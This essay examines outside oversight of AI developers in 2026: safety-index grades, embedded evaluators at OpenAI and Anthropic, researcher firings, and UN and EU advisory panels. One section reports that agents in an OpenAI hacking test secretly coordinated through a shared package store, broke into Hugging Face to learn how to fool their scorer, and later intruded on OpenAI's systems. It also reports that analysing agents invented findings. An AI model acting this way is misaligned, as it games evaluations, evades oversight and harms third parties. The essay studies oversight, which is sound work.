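The index has made some companies disclose more. In response to the institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI admitted that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and Z.ai said that it records all internal use of its models and keeps the records for at least 30 days. When five companies answered the survey for the winter edition, the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called it "a win for transparency".

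Participation has not grown since. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that five of eight companies answered that winter. Five of nine answered the following summer. xAI had answered before but did not in 2026, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. The institute can lower a company's grade for not answering, but it has no other way to make a company answer.

Showing that a company changed a policy because of its grade is much harder. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated safety frameworks before the 2026 edition, but the institute itself notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. OpenAI revised its whistleblowing policy in January 2026 and Anthropic revised its own in March. The institute had been pressing for better policies through the index, but California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also requires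 developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, so the law explains these changes at least as well as the index does. The institute's list of each company's progress includes no change that a company attributed to its grade.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped the commitment the panel cared about most, which was to pause development if their models became too dangerous (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, apparently because reviewers gave it credit for detailed definitions and plans for outside review. The index is a weak deterrent if a company can withdraw its most important promise and still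 get a better grade.

Whether companies follow the institute's recommendations is a better test of its influence than the grades are, provided that no law already requires the same changes. A company hiring an independent auditor would be weak evidence of that influence, because an Illinois law, SB 315, includes audit requirements. But the institute also recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal safety body. If OpenAI did that and gave the index as a reason, the institute could fairly claim some credit.

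## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

The reviewers who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute can check whether a company has a rule about dangerous models, but not whether its staff followed it. Most claims about AI safety concern things outsiders cannot see, such as how often a monitoring system misses a model's misbehaviour, or what an unreleased model can do. The evidence is in logs, test results and employees' memories.

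Embedded evaluators are supposed to close this gap by examining that evidence inside the company. In return, the company usually wants some control over what they publish, because the same files contain its trade secrets. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both gave outside evaluators access on such terms. Most of the evaluators came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims.

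Earlier in the year, METR had worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk inside those companies from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated review that anticipated changes to the section. METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match.

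### The Hugging Face investigation

In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into by the intended method, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. Several hundred then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for clues about how the test worked.

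On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate, and their findings appeared four weeks later as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

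The two sides had agreed on seven questions. Six were about the models and their instructions, what the agents did and why, and whether they worked together or hid what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

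The investigators then checked the transcripts' coverage themselves. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had also supplied the messages, so the check was not foolproof, but other panels that depend on a company for documents could use the same method.

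About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The Decoder, citing Hugging Face's analysis of some 17,600 automated actions, had reported that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The investigators revised this account because the agents' reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Someone who saw only the break-in could hardly have told the two motives apart.

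### Analysis by AI and other limits

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not read them in six days. The investigators handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the attackers they were reading about. When one attacker used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, the agent analysing the incident did not make clear that this was deceptive.

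The investigators could not rule out that the analysing agents had lied to them. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI. Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", and the investigators would probably agree. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because the investigators could check them against samples. The account of what the agents were thinking deserves more caution because it relies more on AI summaries.

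OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the outside investigators did not examine either episode. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned remedies. The public had to rely on OpenAI for information on those subjects. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

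The agreed scope also did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the attack was just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The American Physical Society gave a similar assurance after the Pentagon reviewed its study of beam weapons.

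The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that their relationship with OpenAI had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, because they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the influence, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

METR and Redwood also took part in a separate exercise at OpenAI that summer, under stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each tested the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that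 summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose what it had redacted. The public learned in October that the system had several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its working safeguards, but the two researchers had not verified the repairs.

### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

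Neither phrase says which employee. A receptionist and the head of safety both work for the company, and a large developer keeps many secrets from most of its own staff. Six days later an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), proposed an answer. It drew more than 100 signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. They set five minimum conditions:

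1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
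4. The company does not retaliate against unflattering findings, for example with lawsuits, and the evaluators' funding does not depend on its goodwill.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, meaning the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. This includes private conversations with the people who know most.

The signatories had an interest in the matter, since they included the chief executive of Transluce, which tests AI systems, and a member of METR's policy staff, and both organisations wanted to do this work. But they also knew from experience what evaluators need. The letter's weak point is the exception for intellectual property. Almost any detail of how a model works could count as intellectual property, so how much companies can withhold depends heavily on who decides what qualifies.

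At the end of September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. OpenAI says it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information* reports that Trump called the document "morally binding" and that critics complained it left the industry to regulate itself. The accord created no legal duty. It was easier to satisfy than Altman's promise, because a company can arrange an independent assessment without giving the assessors anything like an employee's access.

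### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, one person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

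Only METR got these terms, which are the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

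OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical but not hostile commentary, quotes much of the announcement. Each assessor has a separate job:

- **Apollo Research** studies whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not tried it inside the company, and that their reasoning would give it away.
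- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It sets its own priorities within that run. The two also have a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- **Transluce** looks for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether finished models behave as intended.
- **Goodfire** analyses the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

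The table sets METR's arrangement at Anthropic beside the OpenAI agreements. Apollo published the most detailed terms of OpenAI's four assessors.

| Clause | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | A defined subject for each assessor |
| People and duration | Six people; press reports give no end date | Apollo: six people for four months |
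| Interviews with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI has approved, with the right to ask for others |
| Internal messages | Internal tools much like those of the company's risk assessors | No access to Slack, according to a critic quoted by NPR |
| Payment | None; METR accepts free access and tokens | None for METR's risk assessments; ITPro and Mother Jones do not report terms for the others |
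| Redaction | Defined categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Saying that something is missing | METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing its content | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The interview clause may make the most practical difference. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic wants its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues who work on the same risks. At OpenAI, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on the approved list. An employee with something awkward to say about a manager is unlikely to go through that procedure.

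Apollo also agreed to publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that the company skipped a safety test, for example, and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say that the company declined and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit, because staff may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true and damaging statement out of print when no document records it, although readers would at least learn that the company had refused to confirm something.

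Both companies choose their assessors, which experts described to Reuters as a threat to independence. METR reduces the financial side of this problem. Its *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for assessing risk, though companies provide access and tokens. Anthropic wants evaluators who do not own its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But even unpaid evaluators depend on the company for access.

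Goodfire is the hardest of OpenAI's four to describe as independent, because the main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire does seem to value its independence. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's help may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders only weak evidence that the models are safe.

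METR's team at Anthropic may be too small. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also have regulatory powers.

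### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Many AI safety researchers thought that OpenAI had fallen well short of what Altman offered in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. She considered interviews important because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. She also objected that nobody could read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues.

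In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about the limits of its access. To study unreleased models, it wanted the same kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee working on similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its first assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mother Jones highlighted the footnote and OpenAI's power in many cases to approve each member of the outside teams. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the footnote comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

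OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for judging safety claims.

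Her argument has some force. An assessor testing a precise claim about one training run may need the relevant checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) more than it needs access to the company's Slack. Apollo's four claims are also specific enough that it could find one of them false, which would be harder with a general promise to be safe. But OpenAI chose the areas. An assessor with an employee's access could notice a problem that nobody had listed, and Altman's words had suggested that kind of freedom.

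The critics were therefore right that OpenAI had not delivered "employee-like access" by November, though it might still do so. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He took this as a sign of retreat, but he hoped the pilot would be a first step and praised the choice of assessors.

Anthropic came closer to meeting the letter's conditions but did not meet them all. The signatories asked for outside evaluators to have the same access as senior risk assessors, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic also withholds model architecture. It has given full access to only one organisation, whereas the letter calls for several, and most of its other partners cannot yet publish freely.

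### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

While these agreements were under negotiation, OpenAI fired three of its own safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, partly over their contacts with outsiders. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. In September, OpenAI's security team called them in and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their messages to the researcher to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings at the same hour.

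Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied leaking the company's intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' open letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

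The three believed the company was really punishing them for raising safety concerns. They had warned colleagues about new model designs that could speed up progress but make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In a letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside assessors.

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a note printed in full by Financial Express in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the investigation had uncovered a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not say what the breach was. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that most outsiders who discussed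 the case believed the researchers, but a company that could not describe a leak without repeating it would also have stayed vague. Disappearing messages prove little either way, since people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide things.

The dispute matters to outside evaluators whoever is right, because they depend on employees to explain data and point out omissions. OpenAI's staff have now seen the person assigned to help METR lose his job, by his account because of how he gave that help. The approved list in Apollo's agreement may protect the employees on it, because they can show that the company authorised the conversation. People not on the list have more reason than before to stay silent. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, though it was narrower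 than METR wanted.

Anthropic's most important exclusion also concerns model designs. Its staff may share most things with METR but not architectures, which the company says have a high risk of leaking. The dismissed researchers were worried about changes to architectures. An evaluator who cannot study them may have to judge whether a model's reasoning will remain readable without knowing what the company plans to build next.

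### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its most substantial findings from inside an AI company on 5 November. The assessment began on 12 August, before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic describes it as separate from the work of its embedded evaluators. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems increasingly build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anybody can prepare for them.

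According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks. They took no payment but used free tokens. They studied data on computing power, staffing and test results, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

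METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure, an index that combines scores from many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the truth were nearer 1.3 or 3.

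It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The meaning of this is easiest to see with round numbers:

1. Call the old pace 1 and the new pace 2, so that the increase is 1.
2. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, it contributes 0.8.
3. Without AI's contribution the pace would have been about 1.2, or 20 per cent faster than before.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It was much less sure of the 80 per cent figure, and thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

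Inside access raised the headline estimate modestly. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of those models had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still have claimed that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

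Access also helped METR discount bad evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work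 harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and so increase the danger METR was worried about.

His reason is plausible, and it also suits Anthropic's commercial interest. The redactions do the most damage to METR's forecast. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. Policymakers would most like to know how long the acceleration can last, and on that question they have to rely almost entirely on METR's judgement.

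METR's judgement deserves some weight because its team, unlike Team B, reached a conclusion it had not expected. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected much acceleration, and Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a finding that frightens safety researchers may attract investors. The company therefore had less reason to resist this conclusion than, say, evidence of a concealed accident.

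METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that the danger from automated research was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, METR agreed that the danger was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further in her own post, writing that, by her reading of Anthropic's safety policy, the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against that policy.

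The terms announced in October might have produced a more open report. Under them, Anthropic can redact only defined categories, and METR can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's examples were customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. It had justified the November redactions on the much broader ground that they removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. If the new categories are as narrow as they sound, Anthropic would have to leave in some of the evidence it redacted in November.

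## The official AI panels and the risk of rivalry with them

On 21 September 2026, less than four weeks after outside investigators reported on the Hugging Face attack, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its own assessment, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Its web page lists disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research as evidence. The UN panel relied on METR, a private body, for much of what it knew about events inside the company.

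Governments have created several official channels for advice on AI since 2023. Private panels can supply these channels with evidence, catch their mistakes or duplicate their work. Private panels can also give politicians an excuse to ignore official advice, as Team B did for people who disliked the CIA's estimates.

### What the official channels can do

| Channel | Who chooses the experts | Powers | Output |
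|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel, 40 members | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | None over companies or governments | A yearly report and shorter briefs |
| EU scientific panel, 60 members | The European Commission | Can alert the EU's AI Office to systemic risks | Alerts and technical advice |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair and writing team, with advisers nominated by governments | None | A long report about once a year, with shorter updates |
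| British and American institutes | The two governments, as employers | Can test models if developers agree | Test results, research and guidance |

Only the EU panel can prompt an investigation by a regulator. If its members suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the Union, they can send a reasoned alert to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or test the model, but the panel cannot force it to. Even so, a developer has more to fear from an alert than from a D+ in the Future of Life Institute's index. The EU's AI Act also requires the panel's members to be independent of AI developers and to publish declarations of their interests.

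The International AI Safety Report grew out of the British government's summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Governments and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers have editorial control. The British institute provides the secretariat. The report summarises research and recommends no policies.

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute at the time of that summit, and both have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Unlike the UN panel, the institutes have technical staff who can examine unreleased models. But those staff work for governments that can change their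 priorities, and they are less free than professors to criticize such changes in public.

### How governments argued over the UN panel

The General Assembly agreed by consensus in August 2025 to create the UN panel, after a dispute about how far governments should control it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, described the dispute for the Council on Foreign Relations. The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from the big technology companies.

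Governments also distrusted the UN's agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations. By Oweke's account, governments wanted the UN to supply only administrative and logistical help, and were unwilling to leave the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They seem to have lost part of this argument. According to the *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, and the secretariat may also give "other substantive support" if the panel asks for it.

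Those three bodies had also screened the candidates, reviewing more than 2,600 people, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. No more than two share a nationality, and all serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries.

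The AI panel appears to have more editorial independence than the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The AI panel's *FAQ* says that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". But an assembly of all the climate panel's member states sets that panel's procedures, including its policy on conflicts of interest. The resolution that created the AI panel did not explain how such rules would be written. Negotiators who wanted to keep governments away from the science also left the AI panel with fewer written safeguards.

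### Objections to the preliminary report

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that AI was advancing as fast as ever, that power was concentrating in fewer hands, and that "control is not guaranteed". She said the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

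The most detailed criticism appeared a week later. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accepted the integrity of the members but made several complaints about what the report left out:

- It named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions.
- It contained no declarations of individual members' interests.
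- It noted that "no member endorses every point" without showing who disagreed about what.
- It warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.
- It gave prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk without explaining how the panel had ranked its subjects.

Dignum had served on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she did not oppose the idea. *Tech Policy Press*, which published the article, disclosed that it, like the panel, had received money from the Omidyar Network. This shared funding is weak evidence that the money silenced anyone, since the outlet published the panel's critics.

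Their complaint about disagreement seems the most serious. Policymakers need advice most on questions that experts dispute, and a rule that admits only broad consensus tends to exclude them. The rule also makes the agreed findings harder to use. Two of the members, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, work for companies that build AI, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). If Barral personally agreed that nobody can guarantee control of advanced AI, that would be worth knowing, because it would be an admission against her employer's interest. Readers can't tell whether she did, because of the sentence about no member endorsing every point.

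The complaint about developers' evidence is fair but harder to fix, because the panel's job is to synthesise existing research and companies control much of the evidence about their own models. The panel could at least mark which claims depend on a company's unverified figures. Tucker and colleagues extended the complaint to estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling, a measure METR is known for. METR would probably deny that this evidence is close to developers, though it does accept free access and tokens from them.

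Two of their questions were whether governments could filter the panel's findings and whether the panel set its own agenda. The *FAQ*, which predates the report, partly answers both. It rules out review by the UN, though it does not separately mention pressure from individual governments. It also allows the panel to write briefs on any issues it considers necessary, as the panel did in September when it wrote about Hugging Face.

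Other critics objected to how the report described AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traced the official definition through several documents. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, referred to systems pursuing "human-defined objectives", while the UN panel referred to systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning people. Salvaggio argued that this wording would encourage governments to overlook the developers. The OECD had already removed "human-defined" in 2023, and elsewhere the UN report attributed harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, as he acknowledged. The definition may be poor, but it does not prove that the panel was protecting companies.

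In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) gave a different reason why the panel's claims to independence needed more support. The panel had called for the rapid spread of AI in poorer countries while warning that a few companies held too much power, yet those companies would have to supply much of the equipment. McNeil argued that choosing which opportunities and risks to study is a political decision, even if scientists make it. An unpaid private panel would face the same difficulty.

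### Ties to the companies' funders

On 25 September the British news outlet *Byline Times* accused the panel of close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) named the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

The UN's public documents neither confirm nor refute the accusation. According to the *FAQ*, members must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but the document includes no commitment to publish these disclosures and does not explain who reads them or when a member must withdraw from a discussion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* gives little information about funding. Its entry for Bengio, for example, lists his university post, his roles at the research organisations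 LawZero and Mila, and his Turing Award, but not who funds those organisations.

Acknowledging a conflict of interest does not amount to admitting bias. Disclosure rules exist to reveal such ties, so it matters more whether the affected members stepped aside. It is also unclear which way a donor's money would push an expert. Someone with shares in an AI company might want a gentle report, while someone who also funds research on catastrophic risk might want an alarming one. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack, published four days before the article, was not gentle with OpenAI, which is evidence against a bias toward gentle reports but not against a bias toward alarming ones.

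Tucker and colleagues had proposed a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must withdraw. The UN climate panel's experience suggests that a committee is not enough. In March 2026 the panel's committee reported no conflicts among the authors chosen for its next assessment. A later *Guardian* investigation found at least 20 cases of strong concern, according to National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. One lead author worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco, but the climate panel listed him under Imperial College London, where he held an honorary post. Reporters could find this out by comparing the published list of authors with other records. Published declarations, which the EU panel's members must provide, would make such checks easier.

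A stricter option is to exclude people with ties. The *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommended a central committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Working groups could include up to three specialists with industry ties. This would have kept Barral and Tadesse off the main committee while letting others use their knowledge. But the rule might not have covered the ties that Ahmed described, because a professor whose laboratory receives a grant from an investor in Anthropic does not work for Anthropic.

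### Whether official and private findings conflict

If two panels reach opposite conclusions, a minister can choose which to believe. The Hugging Face attack was a natural test of whether panels would disagree, since METR, Redwood and the UN panel all examined it, but the UN panel largely built on the private investigation. Its brief, as summarised in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, repeated METR's counts of the agents and their messages, so the matching numbers in the two reports are not separate confirmations.

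The UN brief also described events from May onwards, but the private investigation covered nothing before late June. For the earlier weeks, the panel presumably relied on what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI had also redacted the private report, so anything it left out could have been missing from both documents without anyone at the UN noticing.

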